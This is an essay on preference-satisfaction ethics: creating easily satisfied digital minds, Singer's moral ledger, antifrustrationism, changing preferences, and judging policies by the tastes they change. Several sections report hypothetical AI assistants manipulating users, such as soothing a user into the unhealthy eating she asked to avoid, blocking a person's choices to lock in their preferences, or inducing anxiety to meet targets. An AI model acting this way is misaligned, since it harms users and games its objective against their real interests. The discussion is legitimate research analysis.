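On what philosophers call the total view, an agent should count the satisfaction of everyone who will exist, including those who exist only because of what the agent does. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources, and existing people have 1,000 unmet desires that each take one unit to satisfy. The agent could instead design new minds with 100 desires each. Each mind takes 10 units to make and another 10 to satisfy all its desires, so 1,000 units are enough to make 50 minds and satisfy 5,000 desires. Even if each of the existing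 people's unmet desires counts as −1, the total is 4,000, four times what the agent could achieve by helping those people.

### Minds that need very little

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers may one day run minds much like this. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe ways digital minds could become this efficient, some of which apply on almost any theory of welfare. For example, anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind quickly, and running one might take far less energy than keeping a human alive.

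An agent could also give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. If the minds in the budget example wanted only things like the existence of fourteen stars, the agent would spend nothing on satisfying them and could make 100 minds with 10,000 satisfied desires.

A theorist might exclude such silly desires, or count only desires that their holder endorses or that come with joy, stress and focused attention. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet these requirements by building minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, and supplying close equivalents in virtual reality. So stricter rules about which desires count may increase the resources these minds require, but probably don't remove the incentive to create them.

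Nobody knows how soon this could matter. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median estimates were a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. But many expected ordinary digital minds to multiply quickly, and the budget example requires only that the new beings be cheap and numerous. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously.

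### Comparing desires across minds

The budget example counts every desire equally. If each human desire counted for more than two and a half times as much as a designed one, the agent would do better to help the people. So the result depends on how desires compare across very different minds.

Even counting a mind's desires is difficult. A mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist may also want at least thirteen, and so on down, and it isn't clear whether this is one desire or fourteen. Weighting desires by strength avoids some of this problem, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern method only measures the strength of a preference relative to the same agent's other preferences.

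Some theorists therefore rescale preferences to give each agent equal weight. This mostly prevents a designer from gaining by making preferences stronger. Shulman and Bostrom object that rescaling could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a person, and that it ignores the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something.

Giving each individual an equal say also rewards making more minds. Suppose the 1,000 human desires belong to 100 people, and each individual scores 1 if all their desires are satisfied and −1 if none are. Helping the people then scores 100. Making 50 satisfied minds instead, and leaving all the people's desires unsatisfied, scores 50 − 100 = −50, so helping the people is better. But if the agent can use one unit to make a mind that wants only the fourteen stars, making 1,000 of these minds scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, which is more than helping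 the people scores.

Tomasik would give a thermostat's "preference" a tiny weight and a more complex mind's a larger one, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. Tomasik also compares a brain to an electorate, in which the strength of a preference depends on how many neurons vote and on the winning margin. This at least suggests a common scale, though a designer could presumably strengthen a preference by adding voters. Tomasik accepts that how widely to extend concern is a moral choice, and the factor of two and a half seems to be one too. It may well be right to give human desires that much extra weight, but the instruction to maximize satisfied preferences doesn't settle whether it is.

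### Singer's moral ledger

Several philosophers have tried to avoid the result by changing how new desires count. One attempt began with an objection by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism. Hart pointed out that on this theory, other people's preferences can outweigh even someone's desire to live. He asked why new preferences created to replace that desire couldn't outweigh it too.

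In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) answers with a form of the reactive view, on which creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good in itself. If someone is thirsty, we have a reason to give them water, but we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

Singer therefore suggests treating a new unsatisfied desire as a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the desire cancels the debit but adds no credit. Kazez (2011) explains the idea in *The Empty Universe* with someone who tricks you into craving marshmallows and then feeds you lots of them. The craving puts you at −1 and the marshmallows bring you back to 0, so the trick does you no good. In the budget example, the new minds add nothing to the score, while neglecting the existing people leaves 1,000 debits, so the agent should help the existing people.

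Most people think it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die, but they don't think anyone has a duty to create a happy child. The ledger also fits these beliefs, because creating the miserable child adds debits that nobody can cancel, whereas creating a child whose desires will all be satisfied is neutral.

But nobody satisfies all their desires, so even the best realistic life leaves a small debit, which implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer compares a universe without any sentient life to one with several billion people who lead rich lives full of love, discovery and art, but who die with some desires unsatisfied. He finds it obvious that the universe with people is better. To explain why, he adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, which might include pleasure, friendship and knowledge. He admits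 that this gives up a major advantage of a theory with only one value, since we now have to decide how to trade the two kinds against each other.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that no way of weighing friendship and knowledge against frustrated desires gives Singer what he wants. If enough friendship and knowledge can outweigh frustrated desires, then creating enough new people can outweigh one person's desire to go on living, which was Hart's objection. If no amount can outweigh them, it is still wrong to create anyone who will have a frustrated desire. Singer's addition also gives the agent a new reason to build digital minds, which Shulman and Bostrom expect could have far more knowledge and deeper friendships than humans.

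McMahan also thinks the ledger misdescribes many desires. Thirst matters only if you are going to stay alive, and quenching it may just remove a discomfort. But a desire to finish a novel can be a reason to stay alive. Bernard Williams called desires like this "categorical". We are born without any categorical desires, and if satisfying the ones we develop only returned us to zero, no life could be good on a theory that values only preference satisfaction. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks that getting what one wants makes life positively good, which some philosophers deny.

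### Antifrustrationism

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied. He argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Antifrustrationism gives the budget example the same score as Singer's ledger does, but adds no other kind of value.

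The argument draws on cases like Kate's tree, where giving someone a wish and granting it seems to do them no good. If adding and granting one wish does no good, it is hard to see why creating a person with thousands of wishes and granting them all would. The view also fits the thought that people who never exist miss nothing, because a frustrated desire is bad for the person who has it and they have no desires to frustrate.

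Antifrustrationism gives satisfied preferences a value of 0 and frustrated ones a negative value, so it implies that a life with any frustration is worse than no life. A woman might have a long and happy life but never see Venice, which she always wanted to do. Leaving aside her effects on others, the view implies that it would have been better if she had never existed. She may be extremely glad to be alive, but that is just one more satisfied preference, so it adds nothing. The view doesn't imply that she should now die, because she wants to live and killing her would frustrate that desire. Still, I find it difficult to accept that her frustrated wish to see Venice outweighs everything she loved.

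Most philosophers who have discussed antifrustrationism in print seem to reject it. The page *Antifrustrationism* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, lists eight critical works and one favourable one.

Neither Fehige's view nor Singer's ledger removes the advantage of being easy to please. An agent that is going to create someone anyway might choose between a human child who will satisfy 990 of 1,000 desires and a mind that wants only the fourteen stars. On both views, the child scores −10 and the mind scores 0, so the agent should make the mind.

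### Counting only those who exist anyway

A simpler reply is to count only people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. Singer calls this the prior existence view, though it also covers future people who will exist whatever the agent does. The view is appealing because not creating someone deprives nobody of anything. On this view, the agent in the budget example compares 1,000 satisfied desires with 1,000 frustrated ones and helps the people.

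But the view ignores new beings even when they are miserable. The table shows how different views score the creation of one mind with 100 equally strong desires, setting aside its effects on everyone else:

| View | All 100 satisfied | 99 satisfied, 1 frustrated | All 100 frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +100 | +98 | −100 |
| Singer's ledger (desires only) and antifrustrationism | 0 | −1 | −100 |
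| Prior existence view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric view | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The prior existence view gives no reason to avoid creating a mind whose every desire will be frustrated. Singer and McMahan both think this is enough to reject the view.

Asymmetric views count new lives only if they are bad overall. This matches what many people believe about having children, but it needs a justification. Singer argues that if creating a miserable being is bad, it is hard to explain why creating a happy one isn't good. A defender can answer that a miserable being has a complaint against its creator, whereas if nobody creates a happy being, no one exists to complain.

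The asymmetric view doesn't help with a case from Parfit. A woman knows that any child she conceives now will have a disability that makes life significantly worse, though still worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without the disability. Most people think she should wait. But both children would have lives worth living, so the asymmetric view scores both at 0, and a child conceived now couldn't complain that waiting would have been better for them. Singer makes the same point about climate policy, which over time affects who meets whom and therefore who is born.

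An agent that would never create the 50 minds itself may still abandon humans as soon as someone else creates them. The minds then exist whatever the agent does next, so their desires count, and each unit of resources can satisfy either ten of their desires or one human desire. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would have to give such beings everything and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful.

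### What existing people want

Perhaps the preferences of people alive today can settle who should exist. A published response to Singer's chapter argues that nothing has value independently of preferences, and that decisions about future people are a matter of what existing people want. Most people want children and want them to do well. They would presumably hate to see humanity replaced by minds that care only about buttons and stars. An agent can count these preferences without claiming that anyone benefits from being created.

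People's preference that humanity continue probably explains much of the resistance to replacing it, but that preference offers weak protection. On the total view, the new minds' preferences count too, and enough of them can outweigh the human ones. If only existing people's preferences count, then future people are safe only as long as existing people care about them. A generation that cared about nobody beyond its own grandchildren would have no reason to avoid ruining the climate for later generations. An agent that can influence people could also persuade them to welcome their replacements.

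Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. On the total view, this would be about 99.99% as good as giving the new minds everything. Digital minds could produce so much wealth that humans might find their 0.01% at least 90% as desirable as having everything. The compromise is attractive to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but a strict maximizer of the total would still give the humans' share to the super-beneficiaries.

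To make the arrangement last, designers might give the new minds a preference for upholding it. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether engineering consent this way is objectionable. They point out that programmers have to give a machine some preferences, as there may be no natural default, and that a light preference for respecting humans need not interfere with the rest of a mind's life.

### Beings designed to serve

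Designers could go further and make minds that want nothing except to serve. This would suit a preference maximizer very well, because washing a shirt, for example, would satisfy both the person who wanted it clean and the robot that wanted to wash it.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it can be permissible to create robots that want to serve people. He imagines a robot as intelligent as a human that finds the look and smell of fresh laundry intensely rewarding. This robot arrives at your home hoping to do the washing, whereas slavery forces people to work against their will. Petersen compares the robot to retrievers, which love to fetch because humans bred them to, and it seems kinder to let them fetch than to stop them. He doubts that making a retriever much more intelligent would change this, if it still loved fetching.

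The obvious objection is that engineering humans who love drudgery, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, would be abhorrent. Petersen replies that it is surprisingly hard to explain why this would be wrong. Altering someone who would otherwise have had a richer life is clearly wrong, but a laundry robot would have had no other life. Making one adds a contented being to the world, much as the birth of a dolphin does.

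One weakness in this reply is that designers have limited budgets. A company that can afford to run one mind may have to choose between a launderer and a philosopher, and Petersen accepts that anyone who judges acts by their consequences should prefer whichever has the better life. Petersen also holds that if the robot ever came to reject laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. Because people would have a strong incentive to find such servants acceptable, Petersen recommends a wide margin for error.

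In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating willing servants wrongs them even in the best case. Bales assumes that the servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, so nobody has overwritten earlier desires. Bales still thinks that they lack autonomy, or control over their own lives.

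One objection to creating such servants is that their desires depend entirely on someone else's. A servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean floor. Bales compares this with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. Her deference seems to show a lack of self-respect, and the servant is even more deferential because it has no other desires. The objection works less well against Petersen's robot, which wants clean laundry for its own sake and needn't care what anyone else wants.

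Bales's other reason applies to that robot too. Its makers chose its desires for their own benefit and gave it no others that might lead it to change. Humans can't shed their desires for food and warmth either, but they have many other desires they can revise. Bales accepts that every mind gets its first desires from somewhere, and that creators can shape a mind without wronging it. So an AI that helped people but also had a range of its own interests might be acceptable.

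Petersen's defenders can answer that the servant is no worse off than if it had never existed, so nobody is wronged. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. It can be wrong for a husband to change his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if she is no worse off. It would also be wrong for a couple to have a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life were worth living.

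These examples show that "no worse off" isn't enough to make an act permissible. They are less convincing about willing servants, because the wife wanted to choose her own meal and the enslaved child presumably wants to be free, while the servant has no such wish. Anyone who objects on the servant's behalf has to hold that autonomy matters even for a being that doesn't want it. That may well be true, but a maximizer of satisfied preferences can't use it as a reason, and would have a strong incentive to design servants that never want to be free.

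## Past, present or future preferences: whose count when desires change

Unlike a newly designed mind, people who already exist have earlier desires that can be overridden, and their desires change even when nobody tampers with them. Anyone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences over a lifetime therefore has to decide which ones count. The options are what the person wants now, what they used to want, what they will want, what they want at each moment about that moment, or some weighted mix of these.

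Many changes of taste raise no difficulty about which preferences count. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans to celebrate her birthday at a fish restaurant but prefers steak when the day comes. She should go to the steak house, because she still wants whatever gives her the most pleasure. Her taste for fish was a "limited" preference, which ranks situations with her preferences held fixed. An "extended" preference also ranks the preferences she might have. Deciding which preferences count becomes difficult when extended preferences change.

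### The artist and the banker

In Voorhoeve's example, Paul could go to art school and become a struggling artist, or go to business school, lose his feeling for art and become a successful banker. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, he now rates the artist's life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is better than one that isn't. But if he became a banker, he would rate the banker's life 1. Suppose he would then rate the artist's life 0.

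| Preferences that count | Struggling artist | Successful banker |
|---|---|---|
| Those Paul has now | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Those he would have as a banker | 0 | 1 |
| Those he would have in the life being judged | 0.8 | 1 |

The rule in the last row always matches Paul's view of his life at the time. But it implies that he would gain by becoming a banker, which he now denies. It also implies that money to keep him painting does him less good than the same money spent turning him into a contented banker. Voorhoeve thinks this neglects commitment, which is central to people's lives. Being committed to art, a friend or a cause partly means wanting to go on caring about it.

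The rule in the first row respects Paul's commitment to art. But suppose his preferences change anyway, through new friends or the passage of time. If his old preferences still count, he is badly off at 0.3, although he thinks his life is the best he could have. Anything that restored his old preferences would count as a benefit, however much he objected.

An adviser could instead follow whatever Paul wants at the time. That avoids holding him to values he has given up, but the adviser might spend one year helping him resist banking and the next helping him forget art. The approach gives no stable answer to how well his life as a whole is going.

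A compromise is to average Paul's two sets of preferences, weighting each by how long he holds it. If he has been an artist for 30 years and a banker for 10, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Remaining a banker then scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475, and returning to life as a struggling artist scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. Paul would have to be a banker for more than 15 years before the average favored remaining one, as he already does. Voorhoeve makes a similar objection: the average can imply that evening classes in art appreciation would do the banker good, even though he sees no value in them.

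Voorhoeve concludes that no preference standard can fully respect people's own judgements of their welfare. He suggests a public list of goods that people with different values can recognize, such as health, leisure, family life and the means to develop the values one wants to have. Critics usually object that such lists override people's own views. If Voorhoeve is right, preference standards also do this whenever extended preferences change.

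### Approval that the change produces

One reason to let the banker decide is that he will live with the result. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing what people want, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

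Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objection with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well, so it calms Alice's fears and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

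Alice's later approval would be good evidence that the change was good for her if she would have disapproved of a bad one. But the assistant produces her approval by changing her standards, so she would approve of a bad change too. If later approval makes a change right, and isn't just evidence that it was right, the assistant can justify any change by altering her standards enough that she approves of it.

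Some later approval should count, though. Adults are often glad that someone made them learn to read, and patients may be glad of a therapy they resisted. Voorhoeve accepts that coercion, oppression or damage to a person's ability to think can discredit their later view, but he assumes that none of these affected Paul, and the artist and the banker still disagree. So excluding manipulation may deal with Alice's case, but it doesn't settle whose preferences count when someone changes in an ordinary way.

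### Desires a person has lost

Past desires are harder to dismiss than they seem. Some no longer count once the person loses them, because they were what Parfit calls conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. But Parfit also imagines that he has spent fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for its preservation. His two strongest desires have been that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours, and he wanted both even if he later stopped caring. Then he develops a new passion and loses interest in the city.

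Parfit asks whether he still has a reason to pay. Suppose desires count equally whenever in his life he has them, and strong desires count for more the longer they last. He has only a few years left, so his present and future desires may weigh less than fifty years of caring about Venice. It would then be against his interests to stop paying, which is hard to believe when he doesn't want to continue and never will again.

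Ignoring past desires creates a problem too, because it becomes less clear why future desires should count as much as present ones. People who think prudence requires saving for an old age they don't yet care about usually argue that it doesn't matter when someone has a desire. They can't argue this if a desire can lose its force by being past. Parfit draws an analogy with the view that it is rational to pursue only one's own interests. That view allows people to ignore other people's desires, and by the same reasoning they could ignore desires they don't have now.

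Perhaps a person may ignore past desires only if they have changed their mind about what is worth wanting. This fits the banker, who now thinks art is a waste of time. But if the banker may ignore ideals he has abandoned, the artist can presumably ignore ideals he doesn't yet hold and thinks are mistaken. Each then has a good reason to ignore the other, and the disagreement remains.

### Judging a life while leading it

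The philosopher Krister Bykvist gives an example of a choice in which you will prefer whichever option you reject. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish you were single, but if you stay single, you will wish you were married. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, also describes the reverse, a choice between teaching philosophy at Oxford and becoming a folk fiddler in Sweden, in which you will prefer whichever life you choose.

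Bykvist shows that two natural ideas about preference and welfare can contradict each other in cases like these. One is that a life is good for you just in case you would favour it while leading it. The other is that if you would prefer one life to another whichever of the two you led, it is better for you. Suppose these are your ratings of two lives, with positive numbers for lives you favour:

| | Rating of life 1 | Rating of life 2 |
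|---|---|---|
| If you lead life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If you lead life 2 | 8 | 6 |

If you led life 1, you would be indifferent to it, and if you led life 2, you would favour it. So life 2 is good for you and life 1 isn't, which means life 1 can't be better for you. But you would prefer life 1 whichever life you led, since you would rate it 0 against −2 in life 1 and 8 against 6 in life 2. So life 1 is better for you, which is a contradiction. The argument uses only which life you prefer and whether you favour the one you lead, so it doesn't need to compare the strength of your feelings across the two lives.

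Bykvist gives up the second idea and counts only how you feel about a life while you are leading it, so the −2 and the 8 are irrelevant. On this view, life 2 is better by 6 to 0, although you would prefer life 1 whichever life you led. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, broadly agrees, holding that if a choice will create one of two future selves, prudence favours the one with the higher well-being.

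This is a sensible way to choose between two lives if nobody is trying to influence the choice. But it is the same rule as in the last row of Paul's table, under which he should become a banker if his scores are comparable. It would also reward an agent for giving people whichever attitudes make them most content. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude some that an agent has implanted. He also assumes that they stay the same throughout a life, which leaves out people who change their minds halfway.

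### Transformative experience and weighted selves

L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about such choices. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a first child may do both. Someone deciding whether to have one can't fully foresee what it will be like and may have different values afterward. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul argued in 2014 that there is no rational basis for choices that change the self in this way.

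Pettigrew disagrees. He proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves. If Voorhoeve's Paul gives the banker weight w and the artist weight 1 − w, the two careers score:

- struggling artist: 0.8(1 − w)
- successful banker: 0.3(1 − w) + w.

Banking scores higher when w is more than a third. But if Paul stays an artist, the banker will never exist, and it isn't obvious that the preferences of someone who never exists should count. If only the artist judges the artist's life, that life scores 0.8, and banking scores higher only when w is more than about 0.71. So Paul has to decide both how much weight to give future selves and whether to give any to merely possible ones.

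Carroll and colleagues think the approach is real progress, but note that people who reconsider the weights at every decision may not follow their own plans. Paul might decide to try banking for a year and then return to art, but after a year as a banker he gives bankers more weight and stays. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and preferences are separate, because the artist's weight of 0.3 may already reflect how much he cares about the contentment of a future banker.

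An AI system that used Pettigrew's method would need a source for the weights. If it took them from what people currently want, it could gain by persuading them to give more weight to a future self who is easily pleased. If designers fixed the weights, they would be deciding how much people's commitments count against their later contentment.

### Scoring by the preferences a person starts with

Initial preferences appeal to designers because nobody can tamper with what a person wanted in the past. But as the cases of Bob and the therapy chatbot showed, a system that uses them to score outcomes can get a higher score by keeping people as they are. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in", a term they adapted from writers who worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of whole societies.

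A system can lock in people's preferences without arguing with them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooperative cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare soup. The human starts out enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, but people in this model come to like whatever they do. If the human put an onion in a pot, they would begin to enjoy that too and deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximizes the human's initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block their way to the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score.

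More surprisingly, scoring by initial preferences can also lead people to lose those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every step at −10. The score still uses his original preferences, so the best policy is to make him a poet and keep urging him on. The loss by his later ratings can be arbitrarily large, because those ratings don't count toward the score.

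Some people may think Derek's life goes well, since he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. Another example from the same paper doesn't depend on such an ideal. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, which he rates at −1. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so an assistant can get him to drink two only by making him want three, which it does by making him anxious about dehydration. He now scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new ones.

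### Assistants that follow too slowly

Designers could let a system update its picture of what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models personal assistants that do this, but with a delay. Each person has values V, represented as a point in space. The assistant has a model M of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the equations are:

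dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast people adapt to their conditions, λ is how fast the assistant updates its model, and α is how strongly it pulls people towards that model. Because the model reflects what people used to value, a stronger pull keeps their values closer to what they were.

If conditions change at a constant speed, people's values eventually lag behind them by a fixed time of (α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the lag is 20 steps for people who feel no pull, 40 steps when α = 0.1, and 120 steps when α = 0.5. The paper proves that in this setting total error always rises with α, so any fixed amount of pull does some harm.

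People in the model don't notice the problem because they decide whether to rely on the assistant by how closely it matches them, and it stays 1/λ = 10 steps behind them however strong the pull is. They therefore keep using it while both fall further behind, which the paper calls a "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 remained poorly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

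The delay can also slow social change if institutions respond to what people value. Suppose institutions follow people as fast as people follow their conditions. For the same λ, society then changes at half the speed it otherwise would when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* interprets these results in Pettigrew's terms, as assistants giving all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. It suggests weakening the pull and speeding up the updating whenever someone's values no longer fit their conditions. This works in the simulations, but it requires the assistant to know which values fit. The model also measures success by fit, so a person who rejects an unjust norm that everyone else accepts scores badly. The paper makes no ethical claim for this measure and accepts that resisting social change can be a moral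 duty.

The evidence is theoretical, and much of the result follows from assuming that assistants only pull people towards their past. Real assistants might also introduce people to new ideas. Faster updating would reduce the delay, but the assistants in this model don't maximize anything. An assistant that maximized the satisfaction of people's latest preferences would again gain by changing them.

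### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues tested eight objectives on small examples such as Bob's and Derek's. In the table, r(θ, t) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Sums run over all steps, and the system maximizes their expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Idea behind it | How it fails |
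|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into more generous raters |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | The system needs to win over only the person at the end |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | New preferences earn nothing, so there is no reason to create them | Locks people in, and can still push them into a state they hate |
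| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θ at step t under inaction) × r(θ, t) | Preferences may develop as they would have without the system | Can't improve on the natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural course unchanged | Rule out influence first, then satisfy people | Often leaves only inaction |
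| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) at each step, ignoring later steps | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | One set of preferences is the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it can move the person away from it |
| Unanimity ("ParetoUD") | No single sum: every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | The system should leave no version of the person worse off | May permit only inaction |

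Under final reward, the best policy in Derek's case is to keep him a poet until the last step and then stop encouraging him. His old ambition returns, and he approves of all the years he hated. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

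The unanimity rule extends Pettigrew's test, which asks for approval before and after a nudge. It considers whole policies and asks every version of the person that the system could bring about. Formally, a policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total rating by the standards of θ. Several policies may pass, so the system chooses one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another.

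Under this rule, later approval never excuses a change that the original person rejects. The rule also prevents a system from overriding a preference that someone holds both before and after a change, which real-time reward can allow. But natural Bob rates inaction above conspiracy content at every step, so any exposure lowers his total and only inaction satisfies the rule. For the same reason, the AI trainer has to leave Diana on the couch. Derek's assistant also has to do nothing, because the unhappy poet would object.

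Unanimity sometimes allows the assistant to act. Every version of Charlie that the assistant could produce would rather he drank two units than one, so the rule allows the assistant to make him anxious. Carroll and colleagues find this result hard to judge, but it shows that every version of a person can approve of a policy that leaves them less satisfied from day to day.

The rule also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive, because any new preferences a system could give someone can rule out an action. If a tutor could make a pupil hate learning so much that they would rather have had no lessons, it would have to stop teaching, even if it never intended that result. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes the test, designers should reconsider whether to build the system. That seems right for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but designers who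 still want to build the tutor will have to decide which of the preferences a pupil might develop to ignore.

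## Judging a policy by preferences that the policy changes

Governments face the tutor's problem on a larger scale. Schools try to change what pupils care about, a city's layout affects whether residents come to enjoy walking or driving, and a smoking ban may eventually reduce how much people want to smoke. Yet cost-benefit analysis, economists' usual method for judging policies, takes tastes as given. It adds up what people would pay for the things they gain and subtracts what they would need to be paid for the things they lose. If the policy changes those amounts by changing people's tastes, the result depends on whether the analyst uses their tastes from before or after the policy.

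Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, says that judging a policy by preferences the policy changes is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held so firmly to the assumption that preferences are fixed.

Suppose a council is considering a campaign to make commuters love the tram. At present a commuter values driving at 10 and the tram at 4. After the campaign, the same commuter would value driving at 3 and the tram at 9, on a common scale. The campaign costs 2 per commuter. Leaving aside effects on anyone else, the possible rules give these results:

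| Rule | No campaign, commuter drives | Campaign, commuter takes the tram | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the old tastes | 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 | No campaign |
| Use the new tastes | 3 | 9 − 2 = 7 | Campaign |
| Use the tastes held in each outcome | 10 | 9 − 2 = 7 | No campaign |
| Accept only what old and new tastes agree on | 10 (old), 3 (new) | 2 (old), 7 (new) | None |

A maximizer of satisfied preferences follows the third rule, and here it leaves commuters alone only because drivers start out so satisfied. If the council also has to spend 4 more on each driver than on each tram passenger, the maximizer chooses the campaign, which scores 7 against 6, even though driving still scores 6 against 2 by the old tastes.

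### Wants that production creates

Economists traditionally defended rising output because it satisfies people's wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) objected that this defence fails if production creates the wants it satisfies. Production can create wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, or actively, through advertising. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Finding him the goods makes sense, unless he cultivated the demons himself and each purchase stirs them up further. In that case, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods. Galbraith concluded that we can't assume a society is better off because it produces more.

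In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepted that production creates most wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. People are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted literature before someone produced it, and schools teach children to like poetry. If wants that arise this way were unimportant, all art would be unimportant too.

Galbraith would presumably refuse to count the 9 in favour of running trams, because the council's own campaign produced it. Hayek could answer that people learned to love driving too. He is right that a learned want can be worth satisfying. But a novel can benefit someone who already wants it even if creating that want and then satisfying it did not leave them better off than before. The bystander who orders *The Song of Roland* relies only on the claim that satisfying an existing want can be a benefit,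 whereas the hypnotist needs the claim that creating a want and satisfying it is a benefit. Galbraith's argument is best understood as denying the hypnotist's claim, which makes it a version of the reactive view. Hayek's examples don't refute that view, but they show that it has an unwelcome implication, which is that teaching a child to love books is no benefit in itself.

Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what customers want, because each one competes for influence with other producers and with the example of other people. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could do this. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems can persuade people and change their options while responding to their choices. Such a system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and people's choices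 would no longer be independent evidence of what is good for them.

In the trial by Shi and colleagues, a month of conversation with ChatGPT made people only somewhat more likely to choose an AI to confide in. This effect is far from determining what they want, so Hayek's main point still holds. But rival producers and other people's example probably offer less protection when the influence comes through private conversations with one assistant.

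### Advertising by the tastes it leaves behind

A policy may fail by both the tastes people had before it and the tastes they have afterwards, in which case nobody has to choose between the two. For example, Dixit and Norman found in *Advertising and Welfare* that markets produce too much advertising that changes tastes, even if the analyst uses the tastes people have afterwards and counts the firms' profits as a benefit.

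A simple case with a monopolist and one customer shows why. Let p be the price, c the cost of making each unit, x the quantity sold and a the spending on advertising. Profit is (p − c)x − a, so a little more advertising changes it by

dπ = (p − c)dx + x dp − da.

By the new tastes, the customer values each extra unit at about p. The total gain to the firm and customer together is therefore
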